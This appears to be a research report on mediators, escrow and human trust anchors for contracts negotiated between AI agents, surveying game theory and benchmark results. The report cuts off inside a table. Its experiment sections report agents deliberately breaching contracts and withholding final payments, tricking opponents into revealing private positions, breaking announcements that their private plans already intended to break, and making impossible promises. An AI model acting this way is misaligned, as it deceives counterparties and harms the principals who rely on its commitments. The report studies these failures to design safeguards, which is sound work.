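# Mediators and human trust anchors for contracts between AI agents

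## What is a contract between AI agents, and what could a third party do for it?

An AI-to-AI contract is an agreement that AI agents of different people or organisations negotiate, carry out, or both. For example, one firm's agent might order a dataset from another firm's agent, agree on a price, pay, and load the file before anyone at either firm has read the messages. Each firm then depends on the other's agent, which it did not set up and usually cannot inspect. People who trade with strangers have long dealt with this kind of risk by bringing in a third party, who can help the two sides reach a deal, hold the money, check the goods, or settle disputes afterwards.

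An agent here is an AI system that acts for someone. Most agents now in commercial use consist of a large language model inside a software loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, breaks the loop into steps: the model plans how to make progress on its task, acts with the tools it has, observes the result, and starts again. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose authority it acts. Agents are not legal persons, so their principals bear the debts and losses. "Contract" here includes agreements that no court would enforce. Breach means failing to do what the contract requires; game theorists call this defection.

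Much of the difficulty comes from the boundary between principals. Inside one organisation, as Reid and colleagues point out, the people in charge know where each agent came from. In a marketplace, common rules bind every principal and supply some of the missing confidence. On the open internet, an agent can judge another agent only by its behaviour, which is easy to fake. Mistakes are also harder to reverse across the boundary, because the sender cannot recover money or data alone, and recourse through people and courts is far slower than the trading itself. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to make thousands of decisions in an instant, which often rules out human oversight in real time.

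### Automated contracting in use

Walmart is the usual example. It has more than 100,000 suppliers, too many for its buyers to negotiate with individually, and about a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, according to Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*. Walmart had a chatbot negotiate instead. The vendor, Pactum, said the chatbot could negotiate with 2,000 suppliers at once and saved Walmart 3% on average. Fox Business repeated these early figures in *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. The chatbot negotiated with people, so only one side of each contract had an AI agent.

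How much the agent may do alone varies by firm. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes how a human expert approves the final agreement at the shipping company Maersk, while Walmart's system settles replenishment terms for cheap, frequently bought goods without human approval. In October 2026 Walmart extended the idea to shoppers by introducing profiles, a gateway and contract terms for customers' own agents (Walmart, *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers*, 2026). Customers can approve every purchase or let the agent buy alone up to a spending limit (The Straits Times, *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, 2026).

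Contracts with an agent on each side are newer. *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement* reports that suppliers' agents first bid in tenders run by buyers' agents in December 2025. The claim comes from Keelvar, a procurement software vendor describing its own market.

The same month, the AI company Anthropic ran a small market among its staff, described in *Project Deal* (2026). Agents built on its Claude models interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, then posted listings, haggled and closed deals with no human sign-off. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for goods that included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. The employees later met and exchanged the items.

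Nobody in that market had much chance to cheat, though. Anthropic had promised participants that the exchanges would go ahead, and it handled the payments itself. Each person had a $100 budget and afterwards received a gift card for that amount, plus their sales and minus their purchases. A buyer therefore could not withhold payment, and a seller who kept the snowboard would have had to face a colleague. The experiment is decent evidence that agents can reach agreements, but it provides almost no evidence about whether strangers' agents would keep them.

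### A dataset for $1,000

Suppose a buyer's agent orders a cleaned dataset from a seller's agent for $1,000. The dataset is worth $1,500 to the buyer and costs the seller $600 to make. If both sides perform, the buyer gains $500 and the seller gains $400, so the deal creates $900 of value. Any other price between $600 and $1,500 would also leave both sides better off, and would change only how they divide the $900.

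Now make it a one-off. The two firms will never deal again, nobody else will hear how either behaved, and $1,000 is too little to sue over. If the seller delivers first, the buyer has the file and can either pay, ending with a gain of $500, or not pay and gain the full $1,500. If the buyer pays first, the seller can do the cleaning and clear $400, or do nothing and keep $1,000. The four possible outcomes look like this:

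| | Seller delivers | Seller does not deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | Buyer +$500, seller +$400 | Buyer −$1,000, seller +$1,000 |
| Buyer does not pay | Buyer +$1,500, seller −$600 | Both $0 |

The buyer is $1,000 better off not paying, and the seller is $600 better off not delivering, whatever the other does. Two purely selfish parties therefore end up in the bottom right corner with nothing, although both prefer the top left. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

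The deal can fail even between honest firms, because neither knows that the other is honest. If *p* is the chance that the seller delivers after receiving the money, paying first is worthwhile on average only if 500*p* is at least 1,000(1 − *p*), so *p* must be at least two-thirds. By the same calculation, delivering first is worthwhile for the seller only if the buyer is at least 60% likely to pay. Two honest strangers who each think the other is 50% likely to be honest will therefore both insist that the other go first.

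Splitting the order into ten slices of $100 reduces what each side risks at any moment but does not remove the problem. Neither side has a selfish reason to honor the deal on the last slice, so neither has one on the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier slice. The bargaining failures that Reid and colleagues list include "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust over small deals and then defects when the stakes are high.

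A contract can go wrong even when neither agent cheats, because the two may understand its terms differently. Chiu's *Trust at Machine Speed* gives a hypothetical example in which a laboratory's agent orders 500 units of a compound at $12 each. The supplier's agent confirms "the order" but has matched it to a catalogue entry with a slightly different purity. The agents then settle delivery and payment, and both logs record agreement at every step. Nobody notices the mistake until the wrong compound arrives. The word "cleaned" can cause the same problem. One agent may take it to mean that the file has no duplicate rows, while the other takes it to mean that the file also has no missing values.

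### Six jobs for a third party

A trusted third party is anyone outside the contract that both sides rely on to act honestly. It is called "trusted" because they rely on it, whether or not it deserves that trust. For the dataset order, such a party could do six things.

| Job | In the dataset order | What the job requires |
|---|---|---|
| Help settle terms | Suggest a price and a definition of "cleaned" | A hearing from both sides, perhaps in confidence |
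| Record the terms | Keep the one text that both agents signed | Safe storage and a reliable date |
| Hold payment | Keep the $1,000 until the agreed condition comes true | Custody of the money |
| Check performance | Test the file against the definition | Access to the file and the skill to judge it |
| Rule on disputes | Decide whether a file with a few bad rows counts as cleaned | Authority that both sides accepted beforehand |
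| Punish breach | Take a deposit or bar the offender from a market | A hold on something the offender values |

A mediator is a third party that helps agents reach a contract or makes it worthwhile for them to keep it. A verifier checks whether they kept it, and an arbiter gives a ruling that binds both sides. Money or goods are in escrow when a third party holds them until agreed conditions are met.

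The powers in the right-hand column barely overlap. A record keeper need not understand the contract. An escrow holder needs the $1,000 but not the file, so it could steal the payment. A verifier doesn't need to handle the money, but it has to open the file, so it could copy the dataset and sell it. A mediator could misuse information, for example by telling the seller that the buyer would go as high as $1,500. Such information is valuable to the other side. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes an MIT study of more than 180,000 negotiations between agents in which one of the stronger entrants tricked its opponents into revealing their private positions.

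These jobs depend on one another. Holding the money achieves little unless somebody can check whether the seller delivered. A buyer who controls the release can take the file and refuse to pay, and a seller who controls it can collect the money for an empty file. Punishment also depends on checking. A seller who already has the money saves $600 by doing nothing, so a penalty deters only if it exceeds $600. If the verifier catches half of all breaches, the penalty has to exceed $1,200.

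*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) studies some of these powers separately in a simulated market. Under one mechanism, two agents can sign a contract that requires whoever breaks it to pay the victim twice the value of one traded unit. Under another, an agent can let a neutral mediator trade for it, and if both agents do so, neither can defect. The mediator has much more power, because it decides the agent's move, while the contract still lets an agent cheat and pay the penalty. A firm might reasonably accept the penalty but refuse to let a mediator trade for its agent.

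Other designs combine several functions in one system. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), the client and provider first sign a formal contract, which a software gate run by a third party then enforces. The gate checks a proof before it lets any action through, and it can hold the payment until the provider proves that the work is complete. *The Agent Economy* (2026) goes further and uses one piece of self-executing code as the agreement, escrow agent and court. Chiu proposes a clearinghouse modeled on the one London's bankers started in the 1770s. It would check at first contact that an agent's principal has the money and authority it claims, watch the negotiation for misunderstandings, and handle settlement and recourse at the end.

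Giving all six powers to one body makes economic sense for small orders, because six separate bodies charging $150 each would take the entire $900 that the dataset deal creates. But a single body with all six powers can cheat in six ways, and it would hold the records that might expose it. For larger contracts, the risk of cheating probably outweighs the savings.

Few works study the third party's whole role. Chiu's essay does, but it relies on a historical analogy and an invented example rather than an experiment. Most of the evidence comes from research on other questions. Game theorists study when a mediator makes cooperation the selfish choice, and they generally assume that the mediator never misreads the contract. Cryptographers can prove that a payment follows a rule, but the proof doesn't show whether the data were any good. Legal scholars know a great deal about arbiters, but nearly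 all of it comes from disputes between people and firms. The experiments with language-model agents are recent and mostly use trivial stakes.

### Where the checking stops

All these arrangements raise the question of who checks the third party. A second firm could audit the verifier, and a third could audit the auditor, but the chain has to end somewhere. Computer security calls that endpoint a trust anchor.

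The term "trust anchor" comes from digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature, provided they know whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain key belongs to a certain party. The key used to sign the certificate may need a certificate of its own, so certificates can form a chain. Reddy and Wallace (2010) call the key at the end of such a chain a trust anchor in *Trust Anchor Management Requirements*, an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet's main standards body. Web browsers use a stored set of trust anchors to decide which websites' certificates to accept.

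A trust anchor has nothing above it in the path to confirm that it is genuine. It is often a self-signed certificate, which does not prove that it is genuine either, so people have to check it another way, such as by comparing the key's fingerprint with an authoritative source. An anchor can also have a limited scope. *Trust Anchor Format* (Housley, Ashmore and Wallace, 2010) attaches data to each key to limit the "types of information or actions" it covers, so that a key for confirming timestamps, say, need not be trusted for anything else. Each party that relies on signatures has its own set of anchors, chosen by that party or an administrator.

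All of this applies to contracts if "trust anchor" is broadened to mean the party at the end of a chain of checks, whom people rely on without further proof. Suppose the buyer accepts the file because a testing program passed it, accepts the program because its publisher signed it, and accepts the publisher because an engineer whose work the buyer knows vouches for the publisher. The engineer is the buyer's anchor. But anchors are local, and the seller may never have heard of her. This is a practical obstacle because the two firms need a common anchor for any question they might dispute.

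A human principal is the natural anchor for questions about an agent's authority. When a shopping agent places an order at Walmart, its authority to spend comes from the customer who approved the purchase or set the limit, and the chain of authority ends there. The expert who signs off Maersk's deals has a similar role. But each of them belongs to one side of the deal. Maersk's expert protects Maersk, and a supplier learns from the approval only that Maersk has committed itself. Likewise, the dataset buyer's manager has $1,000 at stake when she judges whether the file is clean enough to pay for.

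That question calls for a neutral human whom both sides accept and who gains nothing from either answer. Neutrality doesn't help with the other question, whether the buyer authorised the order, because an outsider can only settle that by asking the buyer. Unlike a key, which gives the same result every time, a person can tire, err or take a bribe, but a person can also work out what two firms meant by "cleaned", which a key cannot. A person's authority can be limited much as a key's can. For example, the firms can let a neutral engineer decide whether the file meets the definition and give her no say over the price.

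## Do AI agents keep the agreements they make?

Two firms could save the cost of a third party if their agents reliably kept their promises. Two experiments tested whether they do. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had recent models negotiate and carry out supply contracts that nobody enforced. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, compared unenforced promises with contracts enforced by a program or a judge model, which is a language model that decides what a contract means or whether someone has kept it. Agents broke many agreements in both experiments, but the number depended heavily on the model, its role and its instructions.

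### Eleven weeks of catering

ContractSim, a test suite built by Sajja and colleagues, has two stages. In the negotiation stage, a customer's agent and a caterer's agent exchange up to 50 rounds of messages about prices, payments and weekly deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup. If they agree, the performance stage runs for 11 weeks. The customer pays in odd weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers in even weeks. In the harder versions, prices jump, orders arrive short and stock spoils, and only the caterer sees this. The agents cannot talk or renegotiate after signing, and the contract has no court, deposit or escrow to enforce it.

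To score a contract written in ordinary language, the researchers treat it as a constraint on joint behaviour. Each way the 11 weeks could go is a history τ, and *C*(τ) is 1 if that history satisfies the contract and 0 if it does not. A pair of strategies complies if the probability that *C*(τ) = 1 is at least 1 − ε, with ε set at 5% because a careful caterer can still lose its tomatoes. The definition covers both strategies at once because a caterer with little cash cannot deliver unless the customer pays.

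Three calculated strategies serve as yardsticks and as opponents:

- The rational complier earns as much as it can within the contract, and goes on complying even if the other side stops.
- The rational exploiter earns as much as it can from a complier and ignores the contract. In this game that means never paying or never delivering.
- The rational conditional complier keeps the contract until it sees the other side break it, and then stops for good.

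Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in all nine pairings of customer and caterer. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 attempts, but about 15% of the deals did not benefit both sides. These deals were concentrated in settings with high uncertainty. When uncertainty was high and values for the food were low, only three of the nine pairings reached contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple bargaining formula using only its own side's figures could find such contracts there, so private information alone does not explain the failure. The agents also left out clauses for shortfalls, such as carrying a missed delivery over to the next round. They added some when the researchers prompted them to, but the clauses brought little benefit.

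In the performance stage, the researchers gave the models 180 ready-made contracts and had the models play against the calculated strategies. This table shows the share of games in which a model broke the contract first against a conditional complier, a partner that cooperates for as long as the model does.

| | As customer | As caterer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 16.1% |
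| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 28.9% |
| Conditional complier, for comparison | 0% | 2.8% |

A single missed obligation counts as a breach, so the 90% figure makes the behavior look worse than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol met about 83% of its payment obligations while the caterer was still complying. It typically withheld the final payment, after all the food had arrived, which is the last-slice problem from the dataset order. This was profitable. Counting food and unspent budget, GPT-5.6 Sol ended with $366 of value on average, against $344 for a conditional complier. A customer that never paid ended with only its initial $200, because the caterer stopped cooking. A partner that retaliates can therefore punish an early breach, but not one in the last week, when it has nothing left to withhold.

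Retaliation protects the customer even less, because the customer pays first. Caterers that took the opening payment and delivered nothing made $56 on average, while those that kept the contract made $49. The difference could be due to chance, but the customer's threat to stop paying clearly did not make cheating expensive.

Most of these breaches seem to have been deliberate, especially among customers. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, classified the reasoning that agents wrote when they first broke a contract. It labeled about 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the caterers' as deliberate, and another 36% of the caterers' as planning failures, such as running out of ingredients. These shares are rough because one model sorted the cases in one pass, and 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 customer breaches had no usable reasoning. Difficulty does not seem to be the main cause, since breaches stayed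 common even as the researchers made the contracts easier, raising a careful caterer's chance of fulfilling them from 55% to 95%.

The rates also change with details that should not matter. Sajja and colleagues rewrote one catering game as a contract for AI computing, multiplying every sum by 1,000 and leaving the rules unchanged. Claude Opus 5's rate of unprovoked breach, averaged over both roles and all three opponents, rose from 32% to 57%. None of these percentages should be assumed to hold in another trade.

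### One sentence in the prompt

The agents in these games had instructions to maximise their own gain. When the researchers added a sentence telling them not to break the contract, or warning them that they might lose future contracts with the same partner if they did, breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The paper calls the warning about future contracts an institutional incentive, but no future contracts existed. The experiment shows that agents respond to a description of an institution, which is weaker evidence than a test of a real one.

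Agents earned less when they complied. Customers' earnings fell towards those of the conditional complier, so most of their earlier advantage had come from cheating. Caterers ended up earning much less than the conditional complier. Honesty alone can't explain this, because the conditional complier is honest too. Presumably the models were poor at planning purchases under uncertainty, and cheating had made up for this.

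A real prospect of future orders could do the work of that sentence, and Sajja and colleagues derive how strong it must be. Let *R* be a party's gain per contract when both sides comply, *T* its gain from cheating a complier, and *P* its gain when both cheat. Let δ be the weight that the party puts on the next contract relative to this one; the chance that there will be a next contract is one reason for it to be below 1. Complying forever is worth *R*/(1 − δ). Cheating once, after which both sides cheat forever, is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

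δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

For the buyer of the $1,000 dataset, *T* is $1,500, *R* is $500 and *P* is zero, so δ must be at least two-thirds. For the seller, δ must be at least 60%. If two firms both see a 70% chance that each order will be followed by another, they could therefore manage without a third party to punish breach. But the proof assumes that both sides detect every breach, which may require a verifier.

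The paper also considers agents that can commit to a plan and let the other side see it before signing. No one would sign with an agent that planned a serious breach, so an agent does better by committing to comply. The same reasoning doesn't rule out small breaches. If the dataset buyer openly planned to pay $900 of the $1,000, the seller would still come out $300 ahead and would probably sign.

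### Promises and contracts on a coloured board

ContractSim leaves out enforcement, which is the main subject of CT-Bench, a board game by Wyse and colleagues. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board from one corner to the opposite one. Each step uses up a chip of the square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the corner squares. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and otherwise gets nothing. On 20 of the 80 boards each player can finish alone, on another 20 each needs the other's chips, and on the remaining 40 only Red can finish alone.

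Players help each other by promising a chip for each of a certain number of the other's steps, but they decide whether to hand over each chip only when that step comes. The six models, which the researchers told to be selfish, broke 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

In other versions, the players could negotiate a contract before the game. The table lists the three forms of contract and the share of the 140 available points that the two players earned together under each.

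| Contract | What the players agree | Who applies it | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only promises during play | Nobody | 0.77 |
| Programmatic trading | Who pays for which squares | A program moves the chips | 0.89 |
| Natural-language trading | The same, in their own words | A judge model reads the negotiation at each move | 0.75 |
| Programmatic points | How many points a player gives the other on finishing | A program moves the points | 0.78 |

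On the boards where each player needed the other, both players finished 79% of the time with programmatic trading contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with natural-language contracts. The programs did not make the agents more truthful. Under programmatic trading, players still broke 29% of the promises they made on top of the contract, but they made 38% fewer such arrangements because the program already covered some of the squares they needed.

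Surprisingly, natural-language contracts did worse than no contract, even though a judge enforced them. The researchers' explanation is that the agents trusted them too much. Each player needed two chips from the other, but both kinds of trading contract covered only about 1.3 squares per player, so the players still had to trade for the rest. They proposed 1.4 further arrangements per game under natural-language contracts and 3.0 under programmatic ones, and accepted half of them in both cases. Models that turned down a trade cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time under natural-language contracts and 74% under programmatic ones. That fits the explanation, although a model's stated reasons need not be its real ones. Another possibility is that programmatic contracts list the squares explicitly, which may make a gap easier to notice.

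A bad judge could produce the same result. Wyse and colleagues found that the judge, Qwen-3-235B, made 3 errors among the 1,155 moves it approved (0.26%), each time confusing a square with a nearby one. They give no error rate for the moves it refused, and a wrong refusal would leave a player stranded. Frequent wrong refusals seem unlikely, though, because in a version where players swap chips on the spot, they made about 2.6 moves per game under the contract whether a program or the judge applied it. The task was also easy, since matching a move to a list of squares takes far less judgment than deciding whether a dataset is "cleaned".

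In a smaller test with mixed pairs, a contract helped GPT-4.1 when its partner broke promises but lowered the pair's combined score when its partner kept them. GPT-4.1 played Qwen-3-30B on boards where each needed the other. When GPT-4.1 moved first without a contract, Qwen-3-30B broke all 31 of its promises and GPT-4.1 scored zero. A programmatic trading contract raised GPT-4.1's score to 54. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all 81 promises it made to GPT-4.1, and that pair scored about 132 points together without a contract but only 120 with one. The stronger side also had little reason to sign a contract. Where only Red could finish alone, programmatic trading raised Blue's reward by 68% and left Red's about the same.

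Most of these results come from copies of the same model playing each other, usually once per board, and the models are no longer among the strongest. Only GPT-4.1 played each board five times. Adding the extra runs changed its rate of joint finishes by up to 3 percentage points for the programmatic forms, but by 10 points for natural-language contracts. The evidence that programmatic forms have an advantage is therefore stronger than the evidence that natural-language contracts do worse than no contract.

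### Announcements, empty promises and outsiders

The situation also matters a great deal in tests without a contract. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine models chose an action after a public announcement of what they would do, and the choice differed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases. But the researchers wrote the announcements, and models may be less likely to follow announcements they did not write. A follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested three models in groups of five agents that wrote their own announcements over ten rounds. The share of announcements they broke ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.6, in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, to 98.6% for Llama 4 Maverick, in a game about avoiding a crowded bar. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of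 the breaks were already in the agent's private plan.

These announcements were free and non-binding, so the figures are not breach rates. The results from groups that mixed models are more relevant to contracts. When five agents split a restaurant bill, Llama tended to order the cheap meal if the others announced that they would, while Claude and GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive one anyway. A lone Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 points a round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62 each. So two firms whose agents run on different models may disagree about whether "we will deliver on Friday" is a commitment, which is a good reason to have both sign one explicit text.

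Some promises fail because the agent could never have kept them. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots for things like a reminder the next morning. Four small open models, without any tools or information about their own setup, promised or claimed something impossible in 45.9% of replies. The larger GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4% of replies across the study's conditions. These promises were made to users, but a seller's agent could also promise a corrected file tomorrow when it has no way to run tomorrow. A fine would not help in that case, so somebody has to check what the agent can do before the other side relies on its promise.

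An agent may also drop a promise because the wrong person told it to. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that in group chats, larger models and those that reason before answering dropped promises when anyone directly told them to. Smaller models instead kept promises even after the person they had promised released them from the obligation. The signed record of a contract between firms should therefore also state who may cancel the contract.

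### When is enforcement worth its price?

The dataset order offers a rough test of these breach rates. In that order, the buyer needed a two-thirds chance of delivery to pay first, and the seller needed a 60% chance of payment to deliver first. Suppose that agents broke this contract as often as the catering ones, and that every breach was total. A buyer could then safely pay first if the seller used Gemini 3.6 Flash (84% likely to deliver) or GPT-5.6 Sol (71%), but not Claude Opus 5 (58%). A seller could safely deliver first only if the buyer used Claude Opus 5. With an instruction to comply, every agent would meet both thresholds, since even the highest breach rate, 13.1%, leaves an 87% chance of performance.

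So two firms could often do without outside enforcement if each knew that the other had told its agent to keep its agreements. They can't know this, because neither sees the other's prompt, and a principal who profits from breach has a reason to leave the instruction out. Outside enforcement makes up for that missing knowledge, and it matters most for one-off deals and final payments, where retaliation comes too late.

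In the available comparisons, preventing breach worked better than punishing it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a marketplace of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade did better than costly sanctions or a court. It also cites a benchmark, CoopEval, in which contracts and mediation sustained far more cooperation than repeated play or reputation. The proof-checking gate in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* is also preventive. Language models may also prefer enforceable terms. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026) mentions a game in which models acting as principals mostly chose enforceable incentive contracts, whereas people often chose bonuses that relied on trust.

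Stronger models will probably commit fewer breaches by accident. They should plan purchases better, and GPT-6.1 Sol already makes far fewer impossible promises than the small models do. Deliberate breach seems to depend more on training and instructions than on ability. Among the ContractSim customers, GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most and broke the most contracts, and in CT-Bench the small Claude Haiku 4.5 was far more reliable than GPT-4.1. A buyer can't infer an agent's training or instructions from how capable it looks. ContractSim never attached a real penalty to its contracts, so it doesn't show whether a more capable agent would comply with an enforced contract or look for a breach that the enforcer misses.

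## How can a mediator make cooperation the selfish choice?

A mediator can make the moves itself instead of punishing breach afterwards. In *Strong mediated equilibrium*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) let players hand their decisions to a mediator, which then plays for everyone who did so. It cannot force anyone to join, and players who stay out move for themselves. With the right plan, the mediator leads two selfish players to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

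### Delegation, case by case

The dataset order is a prisoner's dilemma, but this version has simpler numbers. Two players each cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player one extra point whatever the other does, so selfish players both defect and get 1 each.

Now a mediator announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate to it. If only one delegates, it will defect for that player. Each player can cooperate, defect or delegate. In each cell, the row player's points come first.

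| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the other player cooperates on its own, delegating earns the row player 3, the same as defecting and one more than cooperating. If the other defects, delegating and defecting both earn 1, and cooperating earns 0. If the other delegates too, delegating earns 2, defecting 1 and cooperating 0. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than either alternative and sometimes better. The dominance is only weak because delegating sometimes ties with defecting, so a player who is sure that the other will defect gains nothing by delegating instead of defecting.

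The threat to defect is essential. If the mediator always cooperated for players who delegated, a player who stayed out and defected would collect 3 points, and no selfish player would join. The mediator only needs to know who delegated. It makes those players' moves itself, so it doesn't have to judge their conduct.

In an ordinary equilibrium, no single player can gain by changing its own choice. The "strong" in Monderer and Tennenholtz's title means that no group of players can gain by changing their choices together, either. Mutual delegation is strong in this sense, but mutual defection is not, because both players gain if they switch to cooperating together. Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (2008), reports a more general result for symmetric games, in which the players have interchangeable roles. If *k*! divides the number of players, some mediator achieves the highest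 total payoff and ensures that no group of up to *k* players can jointly gain by leaving. With 120 players, that covers groups of up to five.

Cooperation is harder to arrange when the players have unequal roles. In *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues studied players who each choose a machine for a computing job and want a short delay. When the jobs are the same size, a mediator can always achieve the lowest overall delay. With two jobs of different sizes on two machines, where delay grows in proportion to load, the best arrangement both players would accept can have an overall delay about 21% above the minimum. When delay depends on load in more complicated ways, the worst case with a mediator is no better than without one. The buyer and seller in the dataset order also have unequal roles, but they avoid this problem because both firms prefer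 the completed deal to no deal.

### Paying the other side instead

A contract with side payments lets the players choose their own moves but changes their payoffs. Suppose both players sign a contract under which, if only one of them defects, the defector gives the cooperator *t* points.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | *t*, 3 − *t* |
| **Defect** | 3 − *t*, *t* | 1, 1 |

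If the other player cooperates, cooperating is better when 2 > 3 − *t*, which means *t* > 1. If the other defects, cooperating is also better when *t* > 1. Any payment above one point therefore makes cooperation the best choice whatever the other player does. There are no ties this time, and nobody pays when both keep the contract. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the same game with three points subtracted from every payoff, and a fine of 1.5.

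In the dataset order, where cheating saves the buyer $1,000 and the seller $600, a penalty above $1,000 makes both firms perform, whatever each expects the other to do. The firms can set the penalty without revealing private figures. Any amount above the price is enough, because a seller whose costs exceeded the price would not have signed.

The two devices place different demands on the third party.

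| | Delegated mediator | Side-payment contract |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the moves | The mediator, for those who delegated | Each player |
| What someone must observe | Who delegated | Who performed |
| What someone must control | The delegated moves | Enough of each player's money to cover *t* |

The penalty must be larger if the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge misreads each side's conduct with probability *e*, independently. A lone defector pays *t* when the judge reads both sides correctly and receives *t* when the judge gets both wrong, so on average it pays (1 − *e*)²*t* − *e*²*t* = (1 − 2*e*)*t*. The condition for cooperation becomes *t* > 1/(1 − 2*e*). With a 10% error rate, the penalty in the dataset order has to rise from $1,000 to $1,250. Wrongful fines cancel out on average when both firms are honest, but an honest seller would still be fined $1,250 in 9% of deals that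 were supposed to earn it $400. Many small firms would have good reason to refuse that contract, and would do so.

However, a contract can reach outcomes that a mediator can't. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one player can either help another get 10 points and get none itself, or do something else and get 1. No combination of moves gives the helper more than 1, so a mediator can't give it a reason to help. If the other player commits to transferring 5 points in return for the help, both end with 5.

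An outside mediator can also promise payments, sometimes without having to make any. Tennenholtz describes two agents choosing between a fast and a slow service. An agent gets 6 points for having the fast service to itself and 4 for having the slow one to itself, and sharing halves the value. To get them to choose different services, a mediator promises 10 points to the first agent if both choose fast, and 10 to the second if both choose slow. The first agent now always prefers fast and the second always prefers slow, so the mediator pays nothing. But such promises are free only for outcomes that were already stable. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator would have to pay each player at least 1 point for cooperating, which would use up the entire gain from cooperation.

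### What the CoopEval theorem promises

A theorem by Tewolde and colleagues covers these devices as well as repeated play and reputation. It applies to any game with finitely many players and moves. Let *s*\* be a stable outcome, and let *a* be a combination of moves that every player prefers to it, so that *uᵢ*(*a*) > *uᵢ*(*s*\*) for each player *i*. Selfish players can then achieve the payoffs *u*(*a*) in equilibrium if they have a mediator or a contract. They can also do so through repeated play, or through reputation with a full enough record, if the chance δ of another round is high enough. The equilibrium is subgame-perfect, which rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out when the time came.

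The proof for mediation generalises the plan above. If everyone delegates, the mediator plays *a*. Otherwise, it plays *s*\* for those who did. A player that refuses while the others delegate can get at most *uᵢ*(*s*\*), which is less than *uᵢ*(*a*). In the proof for contracts, each player that plays its part in *a* receives a payment from every other player, and the payment is larger than anything a player could gain by deviating.

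By the theorem, cooperation can be an equilibrium, but players may not reach it because, as Tewolde and colleagues note, universal defection remains an equilibrium under every one of these devices. With contracts, the problem arises before signing. If everyone has to accept and I expect you to refuse, my acceptance changes nothing. So two firms may have a good contract available and still not use it.

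Christoffersen and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion for contracts that one player proposes and any other can veto. They find that if the range of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest total payoff. It is unclear how this rules out the case where several players all reject a contract because each expects the others to, so the result probably fits best when players vote as if their own vote decided the outcome.

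In their proof, the proposer gets the gains, because it offers terms that leave everyone else no better off than without the contract. If the dataset buyer could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it would set the price barely above $600 and keep almost all of the $900. The seller therefore has no reason to welcome such a device just because it is efficient.

### Language models with a mediator

CoopEval's experiments are a better guide to whether agents will find the good equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. All had instructions to maximise their own points. They played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games:

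- In the traveler's dilemma, two players name a number from 2 to 5, and the lower one earns a bonus at the other's expense.
- In the trust game, one player decides how much to invest with another, who decides whether to share the return.
- In the public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a pot that grows and is then split equally.

Each model proposed its own mediator or contract, and the players voted for every proposal they approved of. Each player then chose whether to use the winner, by delegating to the mediator or accepting the contract. Every possible match-up ran three times, and the models made more than 50,000 decisions altogether.

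On the scale below, 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation. The right-hand column comes from a calculation that starts with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, gives more weight to the models that earn more.

| | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
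| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with the records of past partners too | 0.23 | Not calculated |
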